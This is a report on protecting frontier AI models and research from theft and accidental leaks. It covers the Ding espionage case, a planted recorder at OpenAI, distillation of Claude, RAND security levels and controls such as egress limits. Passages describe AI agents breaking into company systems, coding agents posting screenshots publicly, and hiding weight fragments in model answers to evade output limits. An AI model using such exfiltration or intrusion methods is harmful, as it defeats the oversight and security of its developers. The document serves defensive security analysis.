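The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No company or government appears to have confirmed one in the year since. According to War on the Rocks, the consultancy Gladstone AI argued in April 2025 that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to American companies' weights and model designs. This judgement about China's access is weaker than evidence that it took a particular model.

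The proven case concerns the hardware and software that models run on. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The original indictment alleged that he copied more than 500 files. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time.

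Ding had legitimate access to what he took, so he did not need to break in, only to avoid notice. He turned the material into ordinary documents before uploading it, and while he was in China a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States so that he appeared to be at work. Google learned of his outside work only after he had presented himself as the head of his own company at an investors' event in Beijing.

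In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would, but not that the government had sent him. As an insider, he falls under OC3 on RAND's scale.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the incident among the lapses at leading AI companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the hacker took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

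### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. OpenAI used its own models to work out what the device was and who had planted it, and then called the FBI. On October 9 agents arrested one of the company's engineers, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, and OpenAI dismissed him.

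ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports the FBI's allegations. Office cameras recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. He had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. After the device was found, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which recorded him entering and checking behind the television. He later left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room.

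OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A recorder would be a poor way to steal any of these, but it could capture what executives said about unreleased models, research results or business plans, some of which may not be written down anywhere.

Government involvement is in dispute. Prosecutors cited the engineer's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family when arguing against his release, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that the engineer's family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had originally paid for his wife's and child's tickets. After the airline cancelled the flight, a member of the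 Saudi military booked them another. The defence replied that this man was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem.

The engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6 to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported later that month that he was out of custody. He is not charged with working for a foreign state, and the complaint does not explain what he meant to do with the recordings. If the FBI's account is right, whoever planted the recorder had chosen a target and prepared carefully, but that would not show whether a government was involved.

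### Small teams that got in

Two small security companies entered leading AI companies' systems in the autumn of 2026, apparently without any state's help. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, an Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. According to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

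In October the start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug-hunting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

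Neither firm meant to keep what it found, so these intrusions were not thefts, although Anthropic plainly did not welcome Cathedral's. They are evidence about how hard it is to get in. Salary records and weights have different defences, so reaching the records doesn't prove that anyone could reach the weights. But access to the business systems would be a useful start for a patient adversary, because an intruder who can read internal messages may learn who has access to the weights, and perhaps find credentials, as Midnight Blizzard did in Microsoft's email.

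### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation reproduces a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer sends a large number of prompts to an existing model, called the teacher, and uses its answers to train another model, called the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more likely. It does this by minimising the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer y to prompt x. For each prompt, −log p(y | x) is zero if the student is certain to give the teacher's answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely.

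Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes a security problem when a rival does it without permission, which AI companies' terms of service generally forbid. RAND lists distillation as one of its five AI-specific attack vectors, separately from model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out its weights.

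The student has its own weights and may have a quite different design. It learns best in the areas the prompts covered, and its developer still needs computing power and a reasonably good model to start from. Distillation therefore gives an attacker less than stealing the weights would, but it is much easier. The attacker can collect the answers through the same public interface that paying customers use, without having to move terabytes out of a guarded data centre.

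In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could produce. Anthropic said that as it banned accounts, the networks behind them added new ones. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

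In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint warning that six AI firms based in China had used industrial-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check such claims by comparing models, because a model can pick up another's habits from the large amount of AI-written text on the web. The model providers' records of accounts and requests are better evidence, but providers rarely publish them.

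Distillation is hard to place among the kinds of loss because the company provides every answer on purpose. But the company does not intend to give a competitor a training set, and somebody who opens thousands of accounts under false names knows this. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the laboratories chose a target and got around each block, as determined thieves do. A rival openly buying access and studying a few hundred answers is much closer to ordinary competition.

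### At or just below level 3

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) was among the articles that repeated the finding. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The third level should stop OC3 attackers but not OC4 or OC5.

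Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to. Neuberger was one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because reviewers who can't see inside a company will miss some of its defences and some of its weaknesses. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

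However, Anthropic's own publications support the main finding. In an August risk report, it described two threats as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine several new zero-days. It said no frontier developer could yet stop them and that it was investing heavily to change this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts the leading companies at roughly level 3.

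Press accounts concentrated on China, but a rating just below RAND's level 3 also raises doubts about whether the company could stop theft by its own staff, because level 3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. Ding copied files for about a year before Google found out. OpenAI found the recorder within days, but the room had no camera when somebody planted the device.

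## Which controls work against which danger

Most controls, meaning measures that prevent, detect or limit a loss, work much better against one danger than the other. A camera in OpenAI's conference room might have recorded whoever planted the device, but it would not have kept the source map out of Claude Code. The main reason for the difference is that a control against accidents can rely on the cooperation of the person it stops. An engineer warned that a folder is public will usually make it private, while a thief will ignore the warning.

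Controls against theft cost more than controls against accidental disclosure because they have to work when someone is trying to defeat them. Some cheaper measures, such as keeping fewer copies, help against both.

### Controls that catch mistakes

Cloud providers let an administrator block public access across a whole account. An engineer who then tries to make a bucket public gets an error message, and anyone with a good reason to do so, such as hosting pictures for a website, has to ask for an exception. With the block on, a file stays private if someone forgets a setting, whereas Anthropic's content system left it public. The block doesn't stop a thief who logs in with an engineer's password, because the storage service gives the thief the same access as the engineer.

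Expiring links limit how long a mistake lasts. The storage service checks the expiry date each time somebody opens the link. A seven-day limit would have cut Microsoft's exposure from almost three years to a week, as long as staff couldn't extend the date. Expiry helps less when strangers scan constantly, since someone may find the link within an hour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest similarly making copies of sensitive files expire or destroy themselves.

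Secret scanners search code for credentials before a developer publishes it. They look for the recognisable formats that many keys have and for long strings that look random. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved updates to a project) on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. At that rate, a scanner that finds every secret but wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean commits will raise about 15 alarms per 1,000 commits, 10 of them false. People who see mostly false alarms tend to dismiss the real ones. A scanner that only reports problems after publication is much less useful, because a stranger may already have copied the key.

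Developers can package software by listing the files to exclude or the files to include. With a list of files to include, an unexpected source map stays out because nobody listed it. The list has to be specific, though, because naming a whole folder includes every file in it.

Release review adds a last check by a person or a program. A reviewer who compares a new package with the previous one should notice an extra 60 megabytes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reviewing publications and media appearances as well, because a researcher can reveal a technique in a conference talk. These reviews do not stop a malicious employee, who will not submit stolen files for review.

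### Controls built for attackers

A company normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment can copy them. Confidential computing moves the decryption into a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. In RAND's description, the sealed part generates the encryption key itself and never releases it. It runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and that code can output the model's answer but not the weights or the key.

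The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for routine use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. Current systems also do not prevent composition attacks, in which an intruder combines several permitted operations to get data out. A company could allow only operations it has verified to be safe in combination, but this could make the system harder to build and run.

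An isolated network has no outside connection, so an attacker has to enter the building, recruit an insider or hide malicious code on something staff will carry in. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET that found 17 sets of malicious software built over 15 years to reach isolated networks through USB devices, all apparently linked to states. Isolation also limits accidental disclosure, because a wrong setting exposes a file only to people on the same network. But a company can't run a public chatbot on a fully isolated network.

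Shielding contains the radio waves, sounds and changes in power use that side-channel attacks rely on. A company can line a room or a rack with metal and filter the power supply. Many experts told RAND that nobody could steal a whole set of weights through side channels, because the signals carry too little data. But the key that decrypts the weights may be only 32 bytes long, so shielding is mainly useful for protecting keys. To protect spoken and displayed insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add soundproof rooms and privacy screens. Some of their experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such measures were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

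Vetting means checking people before they get sensitive access and again later. RAND suggests screening every six months for employees who can access the weights. It also recommends training staff to report suspicious behaviour, and cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, the highest of which includes verified interviews with the employee and their referees, but they aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Even perfect vetting would prevent almost no accidents, because an honest engineer can still choose the wrong setting.

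Independent security layers are defences that should each hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of beating each layer, two layers let through one attempt in 100, and four let through one in 10,000. But real layers often share a weakness. If one attempt in 1,000 captures an administrator's account that opens every layer, adding layers will not bring the risk below one in 1,000. Some of RAND's experts described such accounts, which give operations or legal staff emergency access to all the relevant keys.

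### Controls that help against both

A company with fewer copies of an asset has fewer chances to expose one. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting out in a year, by accident or by theft, and the chances are independent, a company with 50 copies has about a 40 per cent chance of losing at least one. With five copies the chance is about 5 per cent. Central storage makes it practical to guard the remaining copies properly. RAND recommends keeping weights in a few managed locations where researchers can't freely copy them.

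Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that the work requires. This limits what an employee can expose by mistake and what a thief can reach with the employee's password. Similarly, an AI agent that can edit one private project but has no permission to create public ones can't publish screenshots in a new public repository.

RAND suggests giving people who work with weights an interface for each job instead of the file. An interface for ordinary use accepts text and returns the model's answer, while one for retraining returns only the figures needed to adjust the model. These interfaces need careful design, because even a function that returns a single weight could be run for every weight in the model, exposing them all. RAND also suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have any access. Some wanted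 to limit it to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or impossible.

Two-person approval can catch a mistake before it takes effect, and it forces a thief to deceive or recruit a second person. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy of the weights. For changes to the code that controls access to the weights, its stricter measures add a wait of at least 24 hours, so an intruder who controls two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Approval is weaker when both people make the same wrong assumption. For example, two employees uploading a draft to Anthropic's content system could both have believed that it was private.

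A register of copies records where each copy is, who approved it and when it should be deleted. RAND recommends searching the network regularly for unauthorised copies of weights, and searchers can check what they find against the register. An unlisted copy might be a researcher's forgotten checkpoint or a file that an intruder is about to send out. The company needs to find out which, but it can secure the copy first. RAND also recommends frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a trusted reference version. A difference may come from a break-in or a simple mistake, and either can weaken the defences.

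The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that the company has set up each control properly.

| Control | Wrong access setting | Mistaken publication | Forgotten copy | Stolen login | Malicious insider | State break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access blocked by default | Strong | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Expiring links | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little |
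| Secret scanning | Little | Strong for credentials | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| List of permitted files | Little | Strong | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Release review | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Confidential computing (weights) | Some | Little | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Isolated network | Some | Little | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Shielding | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some |
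| Staff vetting | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Independent layers | Some | Little | Little | Strong | Some | Some |
| Few copies, stored centrally | Some | Little | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Least privilege | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Two-person approval | Some | Some | Little | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Register of copies | Some | Little | Strong | Some | Some | Little |
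| Egress limit (weights) | Some | Little | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |

No single control protects well against theft by a state, so RAND calls for several independent layers of defense at its higher security levels. The most expensive controls help least against accidental publication, because the company releases the file itself.

### How long two terabytes take to leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

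At 10 gigabits a second, two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to transfer. With a limit of one gigabyte an hour, they take about 83 days.

| File | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At one gigabyte an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | About 27 minutes | About 83 days |
| Source map | 60 megabytes | A twentieth of a second | Under 4 minutes |
| System prompt | 20 kilobytes | 16 millionths of a second | Less than a tenth of a second |

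A thief could finish in 27 minutes, while the security team was still working out whether an alarm was real, but over 83 days the team would have many chances to notice the theft and cut the connection. Compression shortens these times, so RAND advises companies to set the limit as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

The limit is most reliable when the hardware enforces it. Thiergart and colleagues want equipment that physically cannot send data any faster, so that the limit holds even if an undetected intruder controls the software. RAND also describes a monthly allowance for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. If 50 researchers each had one gigabyte a month, stealing two terabytes would take 40 months, even if all of them conspired and used their allowances for nothing else.

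None of this protects a system prompt, a password or a short description of a training technique, because each is small enough to leave immediately under any limit that lets people work. Thiergart and colleagues say that their cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

### When customers need the bandwidth

A limit of one gigabyte an hour allows 24 gigabytes a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large AI service often moves hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controls one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between equally natural words according to a code.

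Rinberg and colleagues tested a way to detect this. A language model chooses each word partly at random, using a sequence of numbers that a computer can reproduce from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server runs the model on the same prompt with the same seed and checks how likely each word was. Small differences between machines cause some normal variation, and a thief can hide data only within it. For a one-terabyte model with enough traffic for a thief to take it in about a day, they estimate that the method would extend the theft to more than 200 days. Their tests used models much smaller than the leading ones. The check also flags faults in the service, which gives a company another reason to pay for it.

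*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a different arrangement, in which the most capable model never sends text out of the data centre. A weaker model outside asks it questions, receives answers a few bits long and writes the full reply. This permits a very low limit on outbound data, but the weaker model has to ask the right questions.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they imagined different systems, since a research cluster can operate under a limit that would shut down a public chatbot. But limits can seriously hamper research too. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted drives, which may rule out training one model across several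 data centres.

### Why an approved route gets past the limit

An egress limit restricts how much data leaves a network but does not check whether the public should see it. Companies routinely publish software and web pages, and sometimes weights, through approved routes, and the limit has to allow the normal traffic on those routes. At one gigabyte an hour, a 60-megabyte source map could therefore leave in under four minutes inside an authorised package.

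The company also sends the file only once. The registry's servers then supply all further copies, and none of those downloads count against the company's limit. The same applies to a file that an employee has put in a cloud provider's public bucket, because strangers download it from the provider.

Limits on outbound data would be least effective against accidental disclosure at a developer that publishes some of its models. Such a developer needs a connection that can send terabytes, so a script that picked up the wrong folder could send out an unreleased model without exceeding the limit. A list of permitted files, or a second person who checks the folder, would do more to prevent this than a lower limit.

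### Fixing a mistake and stopping an adversary

Blocking public storage buckets almost ends accidental disclosure through them, because engineers don't want to get around the block, but an adversary will try something else. A company therefore has to judge its progress differently against each danger. If the number of public buckets it finds falls from 20 a year to none, the block is probably working. But a fall in detected intrusions from two a year to none could mean that the defences have improved or that intruders have become harder to detect, so the company has to keep paying people to attack its systems and report what they find.

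Fixing mistakes still makes theft harder, because it removes the easiest ways in. Removing a function altogether reduces both dangers the most. RAND recommends developing a sealed device that can run and adjust a model but has no way to output its weights, so neither a careless engineer nor a thief could turn on an export function. RAND expected wrong settings to be less of a problem for such a device than for its other proposals, but knew of no working example in 2024.

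New tools also lead to new kinds of mistakes. Blocking public buckets would not have stopped coding agents from posting screenshots on GitHub. Because agents can be so persistent, a company needs to limit their access with controls that would also work against an intruder.

### Unplanned connections on classified networks

Even organisations that take isolation seriously keep making mistakes. Many networks for secret and top secret information test their isolation by running software that continually tries to contact the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks.

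This is one person's estimate, and RAND does not say whether it applies to each network or to all of them together, how long the connections lasted, or whether any secrets got out. The networks may do better than those of an ordinary company, which probably would not test for such connections and so would not know how many it had. Still, 300 a year is nearly one a day, so an AI company should not assume that a network stays isolated once it has been disconnected.

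RAND warns that a capable adversary can exploit these unplanned connections, for example with malicious code that is already inside and waits for one. An adversary can also provoke a connection by making an important service fail, since staff under pressure may connect a laptop to the isolated system to find the fault. In its strictest recommendations, RAND says staff should never break a security rule to restore a service, even if the outage lasts longer.

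### When barriers lead to workarounds

If a control makes ordinary work difficult, people have a reason to avoid the control. RAND cites a survey by Keeper Security, a company that sells password managers, in which 57 per cent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes and 62 per cent shared them by text message or email. The survey does not show that strict rules caused this, but RAND recommends strong passwords that change every several months, and people are likely to write those down.

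The best evidence from AI work is less direct. Scale AI's open documents and the coding agents' public screenshots both seem to have been shortcuts taken in ordinary work because the secure method was harder or missing.

One defense against accidental disclosure is to enforce rules in software instead of relying on people to remember them. RAND's example is the millions of emails that were meant for US military addresses, which end in .mil, but went to Malian addresses, which end in .ml. A mail server that refuses to send to .ml addresses would work better than reminding everyone to type carefully.

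But software can't block every workaround, so the company also has to offer a secure method that is nearly as convenient. A private place where agents can post screenshots would remove their reason for creating public ones. RAND makes the same point about weights, noting that researchers with a good restricted interface have less need for the file itself.

Complicated defences can also cause mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that one supplier's flaw doesn't expose the traffic. They also quote NIST's warning that such diversity adds complexity, which "could ultimately lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations". Staff would have twice as many devices to configure and update. The extra work seems justified on a link that could carry a company's most valuable secrets, but a small company with nobody to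 maintain the second device might be safer with one.

### Backups and lost keys

A company that kept only one copy of its best model could lose it in a fire. Backups prevent that, but each one is another copy to protect. RAND gives the example of Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure system that attackers then exploited.

Encryption reduces the conflict. If the company stores the key separately, a thief who finds the backup can't read it. Staff then have to keep the key from being stolen or lost, and it is small enough to be sent out under any egress limit. RAND's strictest level allows no way to recover a lost key, because a recovery system would give an attacker another way in, so an accident could leave the company unable to access its own model.

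Some material doesn't need a backup. Once a training run has finished, engineers can delete most of its checkpoints, and expiry dates in the register of copies would remind them to do it.

### What secrecy costs

Algorithmic insights are too small for an egress limit to stop, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, which are bodies of information that only a named group of people may see. An insider, a spy, or a researcher who talks carelessly at a conference can then reveal only part of what the company knows.

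Compartments also keep useful ideas from colleagues. Two teams may spend months on the same problem without knowing it. Research often advances when somebody combines techniques from different projects, which is difficult under the strictest version, where nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Staff under that version could not work remotely on the protected insights, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site.

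An internal AI assistant that can read the whole codebase may answer an employee's innocent question with material from a compartment the employee isn't allowed to see. The company can limit the assistant to the employee's own access, but the assistant will then have less information to draw on and be less useful.

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that some secrets need strong protection and that such protection is costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the cost for a particular organisation. A company can reduce the cost by strictly compartmentalising only a few insights, but it may not know until later which ones matter.

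Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's work. Interpretability researchers study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, which can reveal dangerous tendencies that its answers do not. RAND notes that popular software for this work needs full access to the weights, so it breaks RAND's rules for interfaces. In its stricter recommendations, RAND also bars third parties from any access to the weights.

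RAND's alternative for flexible research is a guarded room with an isolated computer, where approved people can run any code but cannot bring in or take out electronic devices. That would suit a company's own researchers, but independent researchers would need an exception to the ban on third parties, and the company would choose whom to admit.

Outsiders also struggle to check the security itself. RAND recommends treating important details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive, since a thief could use them. A company that follows this advice can say that its critics don't know its defences, as Anthropic did when it objected that RAND's reviewers had no access to its internal systems. RAND proposes giving a well-funded outside team the designs, the code and an employee's login, and asking it to break in. The company would learn a great deal from this test, but the public would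 have to rely on whatever summary the company chose to release.

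## What security frameworks require against each danger

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's defences can ask which published list of measures it follows. RAND has written two such lists for AI companies, and a task force has drafted a third for defending against the strongest attackers. The US government's general catalogue of security controls is older, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have added rules. Nearly all of these include at least one measure that would prevent accidental disclosures. Most don't treat accidental disclosure as a danger in itself, so they leave out some cheap measures and introduce others late.

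### How RAND built its five levels

General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considered this reasonable for a company that risks only its own money, but less suitable where a breach could harm the public, because two companies could reach very different conclusions about what counts as secure.

Each of RAND's five security levels has a goal and a benchmark. The goal is to stop attackers in the class with the same number, and the benchmark lists the minimum measures for doing so. RAND expects security teams to adapt the benchmarks, which it does not present as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

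| Level | Meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs for the weights, a second login step, software updates within about two weeks, basic training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, searches for stray copies, hardware login keys, a test break-in by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
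| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

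For each of its 38 attack vectors, RAND identified the weakest class of attacker that could feasibly use it, then put the measures against that vector in the security level with the same number as that class. Experts then adjusted the lists, for example where two measures overlapped. A measure therefore usually appears because it blocks an attack. An exposure that no attacker exploits has no feasibility score, so this method gives no direct reason to include a measure against it.

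### A mistake counts once an attacker uses it

RAND's study describes mistakes as openings for attackers. Its attack vectors include incorrect configuration, additional copies with weaker protection, and exposed credentials. In one example, owners had left nearly 23,000 databases without a password. Criminals got in and demanded ransoms, so it makes sense to describe the wrong setting as a route for an attack.

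Other examples fit less well. RAND cites the 38 terabytes that Microsoft's researchers exposed, although neither Microsoft nor Wiz reported that an attacker had used the link. It also cites a 2017 leak that required no attack, when a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. The stick held details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

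RAND also reports that more than 11 per cent of over 20,000 publicly recorded US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. This is good evidence that mistakes cause losses on their own, but it is a poor measure of how often AI companies expose weights or research, because US breach notification laws mostly concern personal data.

The classification influences where a security team looks, even though closing one of these openings usually prevents both the accident and the attack. A team working from a list of attacks will ask what an intruder could reach, and should find the open database. It has less reason to examine the next software release, because the company sends that out itself. Anthropic's publication of Claude Code's source map has no obvious place among the 38 vectors, though incorrect configuration comes closest.

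### Which early measures work without an attacker

One way to sort the measures in SL1 and SL2 is to ask which would still prevent or limit an exposure if nobody wanted the company's assets. Antivirus software and practice phishing emails would have little use. The measures below would still help, though how much is a matter of judgement.

| Level | Measure | Accident it prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|
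| SL1 | Staff keep sensitive data on the company's devices, networks and cloud accounts | A file left in a personal account |
| SL1 | Only relevant groups of staff have access | Exposure by someone who never needed the file |
| SL1 | The company encrypts the weights as best it can | A public file that strangers could otherwise read |
| SL1 | Screens lock after a short time | A passer-by reading an unattended computer |
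| SL2 | Weights stay on servers | A lost laptop with a model on it |
| SL2 | The company prevents stray copies or searches for them regularly | A forgotten checkpoint in less protected storage |
| SL2 | The security team monitors critical settings | A storage bucket that somebody made public |
| SL2 | Staff who manage storage learn which wrong settings are dangerous | The same mistake, before it happens |
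| SL2 | Systems are secure unless someone changes them | A file that is public because nobody marked it private |
| SL2 | Staff can easily report a lost device without blame | A lost phone that still opens company accounts |
| SL2 | Staff shred work documents | Confidential pages in the rubbish |

At SL1, the company trusts employees to keep sensitive data inside its systems, so an employee who forgets the rule can still break it. At SL2, the company works out in advance which configuration errors could expose weights, trains the staff who might make them, and monitors the settings. It also either prevents copies that break the storage rules or keeps looking for them.

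RAND asks for blameless reporting of lost or stolen devices. This rule suits honest mistakes particularly well, since a thief won't report a stolen laptop, while an employee who expects punishment may spend a day searching for a missing phone before telling anyone. The rule covers only devices, but a company could easily extend it to misdirected emails and wrongly shared folders, where a quick report matters just as much.

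Neither level requires a company to review what it is about to publish, scan public code for credentials or put expiry dates on shared links, though all three measures are inexpensive. SL2 does require developers to follow NIST's guidance on secure software development, which may lead some of them to add such checks. The strictest storage rules apply only to weights. A company could keep every model on a guarded server, as SL2 requires, and still leave customers' chats in a bucket like 302.ai's.

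### Why the order of the levels matters

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 must also have everything from SL1 to SL3, including the training on wrong settings and the controls on stray copies. RAND generally advises companies to make one level's measures mature and effective before they invest in the next, partly because the cost rises steeply. But a company that must climb several levels within a few years may have to start slow work, such as new facilities, early.

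A company that follows this advice will deal with many accidents before it prepares for attacks by states, even though RAND didn't arrange the levels for that purpose. If a company buys SL4 equipment while its SL2 checks are still patchy, an attacker could bypass all of that equipment by stealing a forgotten copy of the weights.

Higher levels help with accidents too. SL3 restricts copying of the weights, enforces rules in software, and includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171 or their equivalent. SP 800-171 requires contractors who hold sensitive government information to check their public systems for it. An AI company would have to apply the same check to its own secrets. RAND's scheme therefore includes a control on mistaken publication, but by reference to another document and at a level meant to defend against organised crime and insiders.

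### Levels for protecting ideas

RAND's second study applies the same approach to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten at their workshop and ten separately, and interviewed eight experts at greater length.

Participants judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could use each vector and whether security measures could reduce the risk. The researchers combined these judgements, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the attackers' score with the defenders' score to get a "gap score". If attackers scored high and defences low, the proposed security level was too weak, while the reverse suggested that it was stricter than necessary. The researchers used these gaps to adjust the levels.

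This method makes the reasoning easier to follow than a list of recommendations would. But a score built from yes-or-no answers mainly measures agreement. An attack that everyone thinks is barely feasible can score as high as one that everyone thinks is easy. The group was also small and leaned towards security. Only one participant listed expertise in AI research, although much of the burden of the stricter levels would fall on researchers.

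The study's 44 vectors include 38 inherited from the work on weights and six new ones:

- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance devices hidden inside it
- people looking over an employee's shoulder
- former employees who take knowledge with them
- conversations that an adversary steers towards secrets
- training data that an adversary has altered so that a model later leaks information

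Five of the six concern things that people can see, hear or remember.

The researchers defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. For each, they assumed that the company already protects its weights at an appropriate level, which can differ from its ISL. A company that thinks its weights are the more likely target might aim for level 4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds for insights |
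|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models kept off the public internet, automatic detection of intruders |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, sensitivity labels, clear desks, software that blocks suspicious transfers |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, reviews of publications, soundproof rooms, false details that help trace a leak |
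| ISL5 | No remote work on insights, travel restrictions, nobody in two of the most sensitive compartments |

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and many AI companies may already follow them. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the organisation works and might need government help.

### Where a careless conversation fits

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe employees who inadvertently share information, such as in casual conversations, conference presentations and at social events, as a major risk that technical controls alone can't address. They define their subject as both leakage and theft. Of the lists written specifically for AI companies, theirs covers accidental disclosure most clearly.

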